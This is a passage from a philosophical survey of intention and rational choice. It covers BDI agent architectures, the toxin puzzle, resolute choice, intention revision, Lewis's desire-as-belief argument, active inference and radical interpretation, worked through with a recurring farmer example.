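
Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque wanted a definition exact enough to use in designing artificial agents. In 1990, Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, built one out of beliefs, goals and time. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings set it out in plain words in *Cohen and Levesque*. An agent has a *persistent goal* that p if:

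1. she has the goal that p will be true at some time, and believes that it isn't true now; and
2. she will not drop the goal until she believes either that p has come true or that it never will.

The farmer intends to do an act if she has a persistent goal of having done it and of having believed just beforehand that she was about to do it. The belief condition excludes accidents. If she sows rice from a sack labelled "barley", she has not carried out an intention to sow rice.

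Under this definition, she can also expect a side effect without intending it. She may know that a flooded field will breed mosquitoes. If they fail to appear, she won't try to produce them, but she would try again if her rice failed to come up.

The second condition makes her very stubborn, however. If the price of rice collapses in February, she must keep the goal because she could still sow some. Rao and Georgeff (1991) explain in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* that Cohen and Levesque called such commitment fanatical and contrasted it with a relativised kind. The farmer might intend to grow rice only to earn money, and drop the intention once it no longer serves that purpose. But van Zee and colleagues report the criticism that Cohen and Levesque never analysed these other reasons for giving up a goal. One textbook calls their original approach "the road to hell",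 and later logicians mostly took intention as basic instead of defining it in this way.

### The belief-desire-intention loop

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned the three attitudes into a design for computer programs, the *belief-desire-intention* or BDI model. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, give the program separate records of its beliefs, desires and intentions, and a queue of recent events. It then repeats the following cycle:

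1. Read the queue and list the options that the events open up. If the farmer followed the cycle, news of a dry spring might lead her to list digging a well and buying a pump.
2. Deliberate, and select some of the options.
3. Add these to the intentions.
4. If an intended action is due now, do it.
5. Add any new outside events to the queue.
6. Drop the desires and intentions that have succeeded.
7. Drop those that have become impossible.

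The second step still needs a bridge law. Rao and Georgeff mention maximin and expected utility as possible rules, and show how to convert an ordinary decision tree into their model. The probabilities go into the beliefs, the payoffs go into the desires, and the best courses of action become the intentions. An intention is then a stored result of the last deliberation, and the model adds to decision theory a policy about when to deliberate again.

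They distinguish three such policies. A *blindly committed* agent refuses any change in its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its intentions. A *single-minded* agent lets new beliefs overturn an intention, and an *open-minded* one also lets new desires do so.

Their main example is a system for sequencing arrivals, then on trial at Sydney airport, that ran up to eighty programs at once. One program worked out the best landing order and kept to it until every aircraft had landed or the next could no longer meet its assigned time. Standard decision theory would require the program to recalculate the order whenever the wind changed, even if all the aircraft could still land on time, and the wind might change again before it finished.

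The loop as written is an idealisation, because its beliefs include all their logical consequences, which no program could compute. The working systems stored only simple facts about the present, together with a library of ready-made plans. Each plan had an event that triggered it and a condition that had to hold before the system could use it.

### Bold and cautious agents

How often an agent should reconsider its plans is partly an empirical question. In 1991 David Kinny and Georgeff tested this in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear at random. An agent scores points by reaching a hole before it vanishes. *Bold* agents carried out their whole plan before reconsidering, while *cautious* ones reconsidered at every opportunity. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the grid changed relative to the agent's speed, and measured each agent's score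 as a share of the points it could have earned.

Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because cautious ones spent their time reconsidering plans that were still good. Rapid change tended to favour cautious agents, because they noticed when a hole had vanished or a better one had opened.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the nearest hole is always ten steps away and each check takes a quarter as long as a step. A bold agent walks all ten steps without checking, while a cautious one checks before every step and sets out for another hole if the first has gone.

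| Chance that the hole vanishes, per step of time | Bold: holes reached per 100 steps of time | Cautious: holes reached per 100 steps of time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.3 |

If checking took as long as a full step, the bold agent would do better in both rows. The best degree of commitment therefore depends on the environment and on how long thinking takes. Rao and Georgeff concluded that an agent should reconsider when something significant changes. They assumed that the agent could detect such changes instantly, but detecting them is often the hard part. If the farmer hears that the price of rice has dropped by a tenth, she may have to redo most of her sums to find out whether the drop is significant.

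### Can an intention be a reason?

In these simulations an intention is useful because it saves time. Bratman seems to give intentions a larger role, since he holds that having a plan puts a person under rational requirements. Van Zee and colleagues attribute to him and others the view that intending to do something gives one a *pro tanto* reason to do it, one that other reasons can outweigh.

Bratman himself raised the best-known worry about that idea, which is that an agent could bootstrap a reason into existence merely by forming an intention. With the original credences, rice is worth 52 to the farmer and the mixture 51. If intending to sow the mixture were itself a reason worth 2, deciding on the mixture would make it the right choice, even if the decision was a mistake.

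In 1987 he answered that intentions determine which options she considers but don't add weight to any of them. On his view, she acted reasonably in sowing the mixture without thinking again if her habits of reconsidering serve her well in the long run, even though rice would have been slightly better. This resembles Thorstad's separation of a choice from the deliberation behind it, and it faces an objection that J. J. C. Smart made to following moral rules. Suppose the farmer happens to notice, without any effort, that rice is better. It is hard to see why she should still sow the mixture because not looking is usually a good habit.

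A defender of expected utility can therefore say that intentions need no authority of their own. If she would lose more by reconsidering than she could gain, keeping to her plan already maximises expected utility. Once she has dug the ditches, they raise the expected utility of choosing rice. When her options were tied, her announcement changed what her brother believed, and beliefs are already part of the theory. On this account, we need no third attitude if we apply expected utility to whole plans, including plans about when to think.

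I find this convincing for most of Bratman's examples, but "apply expected utility to plans" leaves open whether an agent should evaluate the plan once, when she adopts it, or again at every step. The two methods usually agree when nothing has changed and thinking takes no time or effort, although there is a famous case in which they don't.

### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines that a billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have this intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and you may change your mind after you are paid.

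If you plan to form the intention and drop it after midnight, you don't intend to drink the toxin. The contract forbids tricks such as hiring somebody to kill you if you don't drink it, or having a hypnotist implant the intention. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is evidence of having won, but Kavka rules out similar evidence from drinking, since nobody has received the offer before.

Suppose the million is worth 1,000 to you and the illness costs you 10.

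| | Total utility |
|---|---|
| Intend to drink, then don't | 1,000 |
| Intend to drink, then drink | 990 |
| Never intend to drink | 0 |

The first plan is the best, but you can't adopt it because you can't intend to drink while planning not to. If you choose among the remaining plans tonight, you should intend to drink and then drink. If you choose again tomorrow afternoon, you will already either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you worse off by 10. You know this tonight, so it is doubtful that you can form the intention at all.

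Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act based on reasons for acting. The million-dollar prize gives you a reason to *intend* to drink the toxin but no reason to *drink* it, and only a reason to drink it could produce the intention. Similarly, he argues, a reward for believing that the moon is made of cheese would not enable you to believe it, because beliefs respond to evidence. In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, the philosopher Alfred Mele observes that most commentators have asked only whether such an intention would be rational, although the puzzle also raises hard questions about what intending is.

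If Kavka is right, the farmer can't form an intention just because having it would be useful. She could break the tie by deciding on rice because she had as much reason to sow it as to sow the mixture, but on his view she could not have decided on a crop that she expected to reject in May.

### In defence of resolve

Edward McClennen and David Gauthier thought that a calculation made only when it is time to act leaves something out. McClennen, who developed the theory of resolute choice, argued that someone who can carry out a plan against her later preferences does better by her own standards than someone who can't. She gets the benefits of coordinating with her later self without spending resources on devices that force her to comply.

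Gauthier proposed that you should carry out a plan if, when the time comes, you can still expect to do better by carrying it out than if you had never adopted it. In the toxin case, drinking leaves you with 990, whereas you would have had 0 if you had never planned to drink, so you should drink. By the same test, you usually shouldn't carry out a threat that has failed, because doing so would leave you worse off than if you had never made it.

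His argument is more persuasive in a case he took from David Hume. A farmer's crop is ripe this week and her neighbour's will be ripe next week. His help is worth 20 to her, and helping him in return would leave her 5 worse off. She is moving away afterwards, so he could not punish her for breaking her word. If he can tell whether she means to return the favour, he will help only if she does. A farmer who can sincerely intend to return it therefore gains 15, while one who re-evaluates everything next week gets no help and gains nothing.

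Bratman didn't accept Gauthier's conclusion about the toxin. In later work he suggested asking whether you would regret abandoning the plan. A farmer who has resolved not to eat her seed grain may be tempted when she is hungry, but she knows she would regret eating it in spring, so she should keep to her resolution. If you don't drink the toxin, you will have nothing to regret. This separates the two cases in the right way, but the defence of resolve then depends heavily on what a person will later prefer. The prospect of regret would give the farmer a reason not to eat the grain even if she had never resolved anything.

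McClennen and Gauthier show that a person benefits from being disposed to keep to her plans. But a useful disposition can still lead to an irrational act, as causal theorists reply about taking one box in Newcomb's problem. To reject this reply, one must hold that Hume's farmer should judge next week's help as part of a plan she has already begun. This assumes that plans have the authority that the defence of resolve was supposed to establish. The farmer can add that she has made a promise and cares about keeping it, but then the promise counts as part of the outcome.

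### Revising beliefs and intentions together

Computer scientists and logicians have mostly studied what happens to a plan when the agent learns something new, rather than the question of authority. In 2009 Yoav Shoham suggested treating beliefs and intentions as entries in a database that must stay consistent. Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham developed a logic for this idea the following year. In *Consistency Conditions for Beliefs and Intentions*, van Zee, Dastani and colleagues then showed that the logic's axioms were incomplete and its test of coherence too weak. Van Zee and colleagues, including Icard and Pacuit, presented a fuller theory in a 2020 paper.

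They separate two kinds of belief. The farmer's *strong beliefs*, such as her belief that she could grow rice or barley on the field but not both, don't depend on what she intends. Her *weak beliefs*, such as the belief that there will be rice in the field in June, follow from her strong beliefs and her intended actions together. She can build further plans on weak beliefs, but if she gives up an intention, she also has to give up the weak beliefs that depend on it.

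An agent who intends an action must meet different requirements for her beliefs about its results and its preconditions. If she intends to sow rice, she weakly believes that she will have sown it. She need not believe that she will have enough seed, but she must not believe that she won't. Her intentions are *coherent* with her beliefs if, as far as she knows, she could carry them all out together.

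When she learns something and adopts a new intention, she first revises her strong beliefs without regard to her intentions, which prevents wishful thinking. She then revises her intentions by these rules:

- The result must be coherent with her new beliefs.
- She must adopt the new intention if it is possible by itself, even if every older one has to go.
- If it fits with all the older intentions, she keeps them all.
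- She adds nothing except the new intention.
- She drops no more than coherence requires.

A person's final plans can depend on whether she revises her beliefs and intentions together or one after the other. Suppose somebody intends to go to the dentist and then out to eat. She learns that she can't eat after the dentist, and decides to see a film instead of eating. If she makes both changes at once, she keeps the dentist's appointment and adds the film. If she first responds only to the news, she may cancel the dentist to keep the meal. When she then chooses the film, she drops the meal too, and has cancelled the dentist unnecessarily.

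Because the rules contain no utilities, they lead to odd results. In another example from Van Zee and colleagues, a household robot can afford food or cleaning equipment, but not both. It intends to buy food now and adds an intention to buy equipment later. If the only way to afford both is to rob a bank in between, the intentions are coherent, and the robot weakly believes that it will rob the bank. Van Zee and colleagues would prevent this by giving the robot a strong belief that it will never do so, or by removing robbery from its possible actions. A theory with preferences could exclude robbery because it is a bad plan, without treating it as impossible.

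*Rational Revision of Group Intentions* (Motamed, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to groups. Suppose Alice and Bob are finishing an article that needs a proof, an introduction and a final discussion. If Alice intends to write the proof, Bob intends to write the introduction, and together they intend to finish, their intentions are *strongly coherent*, because each person or group can carry out its own intention whatever anyone else does. If Bob also intends, individually, to hold the discussion afterwards, he is relying on Alice to finish the proof, so their intentions are only *weakly coherent*, meaning they will all succeed if everyone cooperates. If both intend to write the introduction first, nobody writes the proof in time and the plan fails.

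Sometimes a group can repair its plans in several ways. Suppose two people each intend to do a job, and they learn that exactly one of them must do it. Either could drop out, and nothing in their intentions favours one over the other. Under earlier theories of intention revision, the result would have had to be just one of these repairs, but Motamed and colleagues let the revision return both. Like the farmer and her brother before she decided on rice, the two people still need one of them to make a decision that the other can rely on.

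## Whether beliefs can take the place of desires

Bratman wanted to add intentions to beliefs and desires. Other philosophers think that beliefs can explain actions without desires. If the farmer believes that sowing rice would be the best thing she could do, that belief alone may seem to explain why she sows it.

### Hume and the direction of fit

David Hume thought that belief alone never moves anyone to act. He wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief II*, takes him to mean that our actions serve our values according to our degrees of belief. On this view, the farmer's belief that rice does best in wet years leads her to sow it only because she also wants a good harvest.

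In *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, Lewis (1999) defends Hume against an example about hiring. You must choose between Neiss, a likeable old friend, and Meane, who is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good, so your belief seems to have overcome your desires. Lewis replies that you also desire to hire the best candidate. This desire is "cold", meaning that you feel no enthusiasm about it, but cold desires can move people too.

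If we call whatever moves a person a desire, however, no example could count against Hume, so we need another way to tell desires from beliefs. The usual one is their *direction of fit*. When the farmer finds her ditch empty, she should give up any belief that it is full, but if she wants it to be full, she should fill it. No single attitude towards "the ditch is full" could work in both ways, because she would have to give the attitude up and also act on it.

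*Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* defends the view that wanting to do something is believing that you have a reason to do it. On this view, a desire has both directions of fit, but towards different propositions. The farmer should give up her belief that she has a reason to fill the ditch if she has no such reason, but that belief can also move her to make it true that she fills the ditch. This would explain why desires respond to evidence. If she learns that the ditch leaks, for example, she may stop wanting to fill it.

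Hunger seems to be a counterexample, since we feel it whatever we believe. The reply is that feeling hungry differs from wanting to eat, since someone on a religious fast may feel hungry without wanting to eat. A smoker who knows she has excellent reasons to quit, but carries on, also seems to lack a desire that she ought to have on this view. But she may well want to quit and fail to act on that desire. Humeans also accept that some desires never lead to action, so the smoker's case doesn't favour either side.

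### Lewis's argument

Lewis thought he could refute one version of the opposing view mathematically, using Jeffrey's theory. Suppose the village council is considering a dam. Let D be the proposition that the council builds it, and G the proposition that building it would be good. On a scale from 0 to 1, the *desire-as-belief thesis* is that any rational person satisfies

Des(D) = P(G),

both now and after learning something new, and that the same holds for every other proposition and the matching claim that it would be good. The argument, which Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, sets out clearly, has four steps.

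1. Jeffrey's formula weights the ways D could be true by their probabilities given D, and learning D leaves those weights as they were. If the farmer still values each complete possibility as before, Des(D) stays the same. This assumption is called *Invariance*.
2. According to the thesis, Des(D) equals P(G) before she learns D, and P(G | D) afterwards.
3. So P(G | D) = P(G), and her credence that the dam is good must be independent of whether the council builds it.
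4. Even if the two are independent at first, some further piece of news will make them dependent.

Suppose her credences are as follows.

| | The dam would be good | The dam would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| The council builds it | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| The council doesn't build it | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Her credence that the dam would be good is 0.6, both unconditionally and given that the council builds it. A friend on the council then tells her only that the council has not turned down a bad scheme. This rules out the bottom right-hand entry, and the other three become 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Her unconditional credence that the dam would be good rises to 0.75, but her credence given that the council builds it is still 0.6. The news doesn't change the relative probabilities of the ways the council might build the dam, so the dam's desirability stays at 0.6 and no longer matches her unconditional credence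 that it would be good.

We can't avoid the problem by requiring only that the two numbers be close. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) points out that the gap can be large and go in either direction. If her friend had told her instead that the council was not building a good dam, her credence that the dam would be good would have been 0.43, and her credence that it would be good given that the council builds it would have been 0.

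### Replies to Lewis

The thesis allows only two levels of goodness, good and not good, and this causes trouble even without Lewis's argument. In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen off your boat. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, so by the thesis its desirability is close to 1. Saving both seems about twice as desirable, but credence cannot exceed 1. If six friends had fallen in, saving all of them could be six times as desirable to you as saving Ann only if your credence that saving Ann would be good were at most one sixth.

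Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, therefore rejects the thesis and equates desire with expected goodness:

Des(A) = Σ g × P(the world is good to degree g | A).

Saving Ann can now have a value of 5 and saving both friends a value of 10, even if you are certain of both values. Lewis's argument doesn't apply to this formula, because the probabilities in it are already conditional on A. If we give the world a value of 1 when the council builds a good dam and 0 when it builds a bad one, the desirability of building is 0.6 both before and after the friend's news.

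But Broome's formula does not settle the dispute with Hume, since Broome thinks both sides should accept it. A Humean can add that people's desires determine how good each world is. Williams also notes that the formula connects desires only with beliefs about complete outcomes. Somebody who thinks the belief "giving this money to charity is good" can move us by itself will want a more direct connection between belief and desire.

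Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest that an opponent of Hume can keep the thesis by adopting causal decision theory, because Invariance then fails. In Newcomb's problem, if your credence that the opaque box is full is 0.5, taking both boxes is worth $501,000 by the causal formula. If you then learn that you will take both, your credence drops to 0.1 and the value of taking both drops to $101,000.

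Lewis was a causal decision theorist, but he used the causal formula to measure which act to choose and Jeffrey's to measure what to hope for. If you woke up having forgotten your choice, you would hope that you had taken one box. Byrne and Hájek find it odd that a person could want something all things considered, be able to bring it about, and yet be rational not to do so. Williams replies that changing the formula does not easily avoid Lewis's argument. If an agent is certain how outcomes depend on her acts, the causal and evidential values are the same, so the argument still applies to her.

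Stefánsson also rejects Invariance, arguing in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* (2014) that it is inconsistent with Jeffrey's theory. Jeffrey measured a proposition's desirability by the value of the news that it is true, and assigned zero to any proposition that is certain to be true. If you are already sure that you will survive the day, hearing that you will tells you nothing new. So once the farmer has learned that the council is building the dam, the dam's desirability should be zero, however much she wanted it before.

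Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, replies that this is only a question of where we put the zero. Suppose two possibilities are equally likely and have values of 1 and −1, and you learn that the worse one is actual. Its desirability is still −1 on the original scale, but it is 0 if we move the zero to the value of your situation as you now see it. Schwarz thinks neither scale is more correct than the other. This seems right, so Stefánsson's point isn't enough by itself to defend the thesis. After her friend's news, the farmer's desire for the dam is 0.6 on the original scale, while her credence that it would be good is 0.75, and moving the zero gives us no reason to expect the two to match.

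Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, deny that news has to make goodness depend on the facts. They describe each possibility by a pair, one part for all the facts and the other for all the truths about value, and calculate the pair's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its parts. Learning a pure fact then never changes a credence about pure value, so the thesis and Invariance can both hold for factual propositions. The friend's news about the dam mixed facts with values. They think that we should expect such news to change our evaluations, and that we have no reason to insist on Invariance in these cases.

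This shows that the thesis is consistent, but only under demanding conditions. Whether the dam is good depends on facts such as how much farmland it would flood, so "the dam would be good" is not purely a claim about value. Bradley and List accept that the thesis is most plausible for complete descriptions of the facts. Their separation also means that the farmer cannot learn about value from facts. She cannot, for example, treat the approval of people she considers wise as evidence of what matters.

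Hájek and Pettit drop the assumption that "good" always picks out the same proposition. Perhaps what the farmer means by "the dam would be good" depends on her own credences and values. When her friend's news changes those, the proposition whose probability rose to 0.75 may no longer be the one she would express with those words. Lewis foresaw this reply and thought it too easy, since for almost any degree of desire, some proposition has a matching credence. Hájek and Pettit answer that some ethical theories give a principled account of how the meaning shifts. For example, if the right act for a person is the one that maximises expected goodness by her own credences, what counts as right for her changes as she learns more.

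This view makes disagreement harder to explain. If "good" means "I approve of it", the farmer and her neighbour don't contradict each other when she calls the dam good and he denies it. Hájek and Pettit think the two neighbours still have something to discuss if both assume that people with the same information would have the same attitudes, because their difference in attitude then suggests that one of them has made a mistake.

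If a rational person can learn any piece of news, Lewis's argument rules out equating the strength of a desire with a credence in one fixed proposition. It leaves open a bridge law that replaces utilities with beliefs about how good things are.

### Maximising expected goodness

Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, proposes such a law. He asks what a preference is supposed to be and considers three answers.

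If preferences are likings, you can have conflicting preferences without being irrational. You can enjoy somebody's company because he is witty and dislike it because he is callous, so your likings need not produce a single ranking of the options.

If preferences are choices, they depend on what else is available. Suppose you are willing to choose either an army post or the priesthood. If a better-paid army post comes up, you rule out the original post but not the priesthood. You now "prefer" the priesthood to the original post, although you didn't before, and no fixed utilities can represent both attitudes.

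If preferences are judgments about which option is better, they may not guide choice correctly. Suppose the farmer has a credence of 0.55 that rice would be better than barley by 1, and a credence of 0.45 that it would be worse by 20. She thinks rice is probably better, but she should sow barley, because on average rice is worse by 8.45.

That calculation weights each degree of goodness by her credence in it. Wedgwood concludes that rational choices maximise expected goodness, and that we then do not need preferences or utilities.

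However, it seems rational to be cautious about any ordinary kind of goodness, for example by taking 100 units for certain over an even chance of 201 or nothing. Wedgwood accepts this, so he proposes that a rational person maximises the expectation of a special kind of goodness, "choiceworthiness". He adds that it may leave some options unranked and can depend on which others are available, and admits that the idea needs much more work. Until we can tell how choiceworthy an outcome is without first knowing which choices are rational, the farmer can learn little from the rule about what to do.

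The rule also doesn't show that belief alone can move the farmer to act. As Bradley and Stefánsson point out, Humeans can accept that rationality requires people with certain beliefs to have certain desires. A Humean can likewise agree that the farmer ought to do what she expects to be best, but add that she won't do it unless she wants to.

### Preferences written as probabilities

Active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, combines beliefs and desires in another way. It represents what an agent wants by a probability distribution over the observations she might make, in which the ones she likes best have the highest probabilities. She then chooses the act, or the series of acts, with the lowest *expected free energy*. For a single act a, we can write this as

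G(a) = −Σ P(o | a) × log C(o) − I(a).

Here P(o | a) is her credence that she will observe o if she does a, and C(o) is the probability of o in the distribution that represents her preferences. The sum, with its minus sign, is the preference term. It is low when the act is likely to bring observations she likes. I(a) is how much she expects to learn about hidden facts, measured by how far, on average, her later credences about them diverge from her present ones.

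Suppose the farmer's new field is equally likely to be sand or clay, and she will see only whether the harvest is good or poor. Barley has a 0.6 chance of a good harvest on either soil. Beans always give a good harvest on sand and a poor one on clay. Let C assign 0.9 to a good harvest and 0.1 to a poor one.

| | Barley | Beans |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good harvest | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Preference term | 0.98 | 1.20 |
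| Expected information | 0 | 0.69 |
| Expected free energy | 0.98 | 0.51 |

The farmer who minimises expected free energy sows beans because the harvest will reveal what kind of soil she has. An expected utility maximiser whose utilities were the logarithms of C, and who cared only about this harvest, would sow barley. She would still value information about the soil if it might change what she sowed later, as with the weather forecast. The farmer who minimises expected free energy would sow beans even if she were selling the field after the harvest.

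The two rules agree when every act is equally informative, or when the preferences are strong enough to outweigh any difference in information. In this example, being strong enough means that the probability of a good harvest in C must be more than 1,024 times that of a poor one.

Although C is a probability distribution, by the test of direction of fit it represents a desire rather than a belief. The farmer's credence in a good barley harvest is 0.6, while its probability in C is 0.9. If her crops failed year after year, she should lower her credence, but she would have no reason to lower the probability in C, because she would want good harvests as much as ever. The formula therefore still has two separate inputs, a belief and a desire, both written as probabilities.

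Some supporters of active inference regard expected utility as a special case of it. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, compares active inference with microeconomics and disputes the examples these supporters have used. In one, an agent in a T-shaped maze has two moves to find a reward in the left or right arm. She can guess an arm, which yields 1 or −1 and which she can't leave, or first look at a cue that shows where the reward is. Supporters had used the example to claim that an expected utility maximiser doesn't care about the cue. Kuhn points out that guessing is worth 0 on average, while looking first guarantees 1, so a maximiser will look first.

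In another version, she can correct a wrong guess. Guessing then yields a reward of 2 or 0 and looking first yields 1, so she is indifferent if her utility is proportional to the reward. If her utility flattens out as the reward grows, she looks first. For example, if her utility is the square root of the reward, looking first has an expected utility of 1 and guessing has about 0.71.

Kuhn also describes a paraglider choosing between two mountains. She has a 0.6 chance of reaching the top of a 1 km mountain or a 0.4 chance of reaching the top of a 1.5 km one, and otherwise ends up in a chasm. Kuhn's active inference agent is indifferent between them, while a cautious expected utility maximiser picks the lower mountain. This is a weaker example, because a different preference distribution could break the tie in active inference too.

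Kuhn then considers agents who maximise expected utility minus an information cost, like the one Ortega and Braun described. Kuhn finds that such an agent chooses as an active inference agent does when she can observe the state of the world fully, but that the results differ slightly when part of the state is hidden. To get the match, Kuhn treats the distribution that is best for the limited agent as the agent's goal, and assumes that this goal is the same whichever act she chooses. The result therefore connects active inference with one modification of expected utility, but doesn't make ordinary expected utility a special case of active inference.

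The formula also doesn't follow from the principle its supporters use to motivate it, that agents act to keep surprise low. The surprise of an observation is −log C(o), so minimising expected surprise gives only the preference term, and the farmer would sow barley. The value of information needs a separate justification. When the agent can observe everything, both terms follow from the assumption that she tries to make the probabilities of her outcomes match C, but that is a different principle and can conflict with keeping surprise low. Suppose C gives a good harvest 0.8 and a poor one 0.2. A crop that never fails has an expected surprise of 0.22, while one that fails a fifth of the time has an expected surprise of 0.50. The crop that sometimes fails matches C exactly, so its expected free energy is 0, compared with 0.22 for the crop that never fails. The farmer would therefore choose the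 crop that sometimes fails, although she prefers good harvests.

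## Inferring beliefs and preferences from actions

A neighbour who sees beans in the farmer's new field can't tell whether she expected a good harvest or only wanted to learn what soil she has. To infer her beliefs and preferences from what she planted, he has to assume some rule for how they lead to her actions. How much he can learn depends on that rule and on how many of her other choices he has seen.

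### Measuring belief by what people will do

In 1926 Ramsey proposed measuring the strength of a belief by how far a person would act on it. As Buchak explains, philosophers of the time were reluctant to use degrees of belief that nobody could measure through behaviour. In Ramsey's example, a traveller at a crossroads thinks she knows which road is right, and sees somebody across the fields whom she could ask. Suppose the right road is worth 100 to her and the wrong one 0, and she would make the detour to ask if it reduced the value of her trip by less than 20, but not if it reduced it by more. At exactly 20, she is indifferent between asking, which gives her 80 for certain, and taking the road she thinks is right, which has an expected value of 100 times her credence. Her credence is therefore 0.8.

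This calculation assumes that we already know what each road is worth to her. Ramsey therefore measured values first, with his bets on a coin, and then used them to define her other credences. If she is indifferent between a prize worth a for certain and a bet that pays b if a proposition is true and c if it is false, her credence in it is

(a − c) ÷ (b − c).

He measured conditional credences with bets whose payoffs differ only if some condition holds. Suppose the farmer is indifferent between two bets that pay the same unless the year is dry. In a dry year, the first pays 60, while the second pays 100 if the price of rice rises and 0 if it doesn't. Her credence that the price will rise, given a dry year, is then 0.6.

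Ramsey's definitions work only for somebody who maximises expected utility. Suppose a farmer weights chances by their squares, as Buchak's theory allows. If her credence in a wet year is 0.3, she values a bet that pays 100 in a wet year at only 9, and Ramsey's formula would put her credence at 0.09. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* distinguishes the problem of measuring belief and desire from that of justifying decision theory, and Ramsey's bets address only the first. Ramsey's 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* gives up his earlier psychological reading of subjective probability and treats subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we maximise expected utility.

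### Making sense of a whole person

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man, Karl, including how his body moves and what light and sound reach it, but nothing about what he believes, what he wants or what his words mean. Lewis asks which principles would let the physical facts determine the rest.

Lewis's *Rationalization Principle* applies expected utility maximisation in reverse, from actions to beliefs and desires. We should ascribe to Karl, the person we are interpreting, beliefs and desires that give his actual movement at a given moment the highest expected utility of all those he could have made. Many strange combinations of beliefs and desires would pass this test, so Lewis adds a *Principle of Charity*. It requires us to ascribe to Karl roughly the beliefs we would have had on his evidence, and roughly the desires we would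 have had given his beliefs. For example, we may ascribe an exaggerated fear of drought to Karl if he grew up in a desert, but should hesitate to ascribe it to somebody who has only ever seen rain.

Lewis holds that such principles come close to defining belief and desire. A person may have no beliefs at all, but any beliefs they have must more or less fit the principles. On this view, we can't first find out what people believe and want and then check whether they are at least roughly rational, because a creature that never came close to rationality would have no beliefs or desires.

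Donald Davidson tried to work out what a person's words mean at the same time as her beliefs and preferences. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson explain his procedure in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*. An interpreter who doesn't understand the speaker's sentences observes which of two she would rather have true. The pattern of her choices is supposed to show which of her words means "not both", and from this the interpreter can work out her other logical words. The interpreter then uses Jeffrey's theory to find how strongly she believes each sentence, and finally chooses meanings that make most of what she believes true.

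The interpreter also has to decide how the person sees the options. In an example of Broome's that Buchak discusses, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. Mountaineering frightens him, Rome bores him, and he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. His preferences are circular if staying at home is a single outcome, but consistent if staying at home after turning down mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome.

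Such distinctions limit what we can infer from Maurice's actions. He can never choose between the two kinds of staying at home, so no action of his could show which he prefers. And the more finely we divide his options, the less we can learn about his next choice from his past ones.

### Different minds behind the same choices

Even if we know how the farmer sees her options and that she maximises expected utility, her choices may not reveal her credences. Suppose we double her credence in a dry year to 0.6, halve her credence in a normal one to 0.2, and lower her credence in a wet one from 0.3 to 0.2. If we also halve all the utilities in the dry column, double those in the normal column and multiply those in the wet column by 1.5, each option's expected utility stays the same.

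| | Dry (0.6) | Normal (0.2) | Wet (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barley | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Mixed | 10 | 120 | 105 |
| Rice | 0 | 110 | 150 |

The expected utilities are still 40, 51 and 52. In general, we can multiply the credence in any state by some number and divide the utilities in that state by the same number without changing the expected utilities, because only the product enters the sum. The original farmer thinks a normal year is most likely, while this one expects a drought but cares less about what happens if there is one.

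We can't tell the two farmers apart by their bets, because the value of a prize to the new farmer also depends on the weather. A prize worth 100 to the original farmer in any weather is worth 50 to the new one in a dry year and 150 in a wet one, so both are indifferent between winning it if the year is dry and winning it if the year is wet. They also still rank the crops alike if both learn that the year won't be dry and revise their credences correctly. Their choices would differ if they could control the weather. With barley in the ground, the original farmer would pay nothing to turn a dry year into a wet one, but the new one would pay a good deal, because the same barley is worth 20 to her in a dry year and 60 in a wet one.

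Savage requires each outcome to be equally good in every state. This excludes the second farmer, which is why Savage's theorem can deliver a single set of credences. But Meacham and Weisberg (2011) observe in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that the theorem then misdescribes anyone for whom the value of an outcome, such as a full barn, depends on the state.

Lewis and Davidson both relied on Jeffrey's theory, which doesn't make this requirement. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no existing theory would serve Lewis and Davidson's purpose. Jeffrey's own axioms leave credences too indeterminate, as with the farmer who had already sown her rice. Stronger axioms can settle them, but ordinary people don't satisfy those axioms. Joyce's separate "more likely than" relation would also help, but the interpreter can't infer it from the bodily movements of Karla,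 their version of Karl. They mention that one could avoid the problem by assuming that for anything Karla wants there is something she wants more, but it seems wrong to deny beliefs to everybody whose desires have a limit.

Lewis would answer that if two interpretations still fit and only one is right, we haven't yet found all the principles. Charity might help, since it favours the interpretation on which the farmer's credences match the weather records. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that the interpreter can't apply Charity until he knows what Karla takes her evidence to be, which is already a fact about her mind. Their argument is strongest against interpreters who start from physical facts alone. The farmer's neighbour can talk to her and knows what she has read about the weather, so he is in a much better position to interpret her.

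### Another rule with other beliefs

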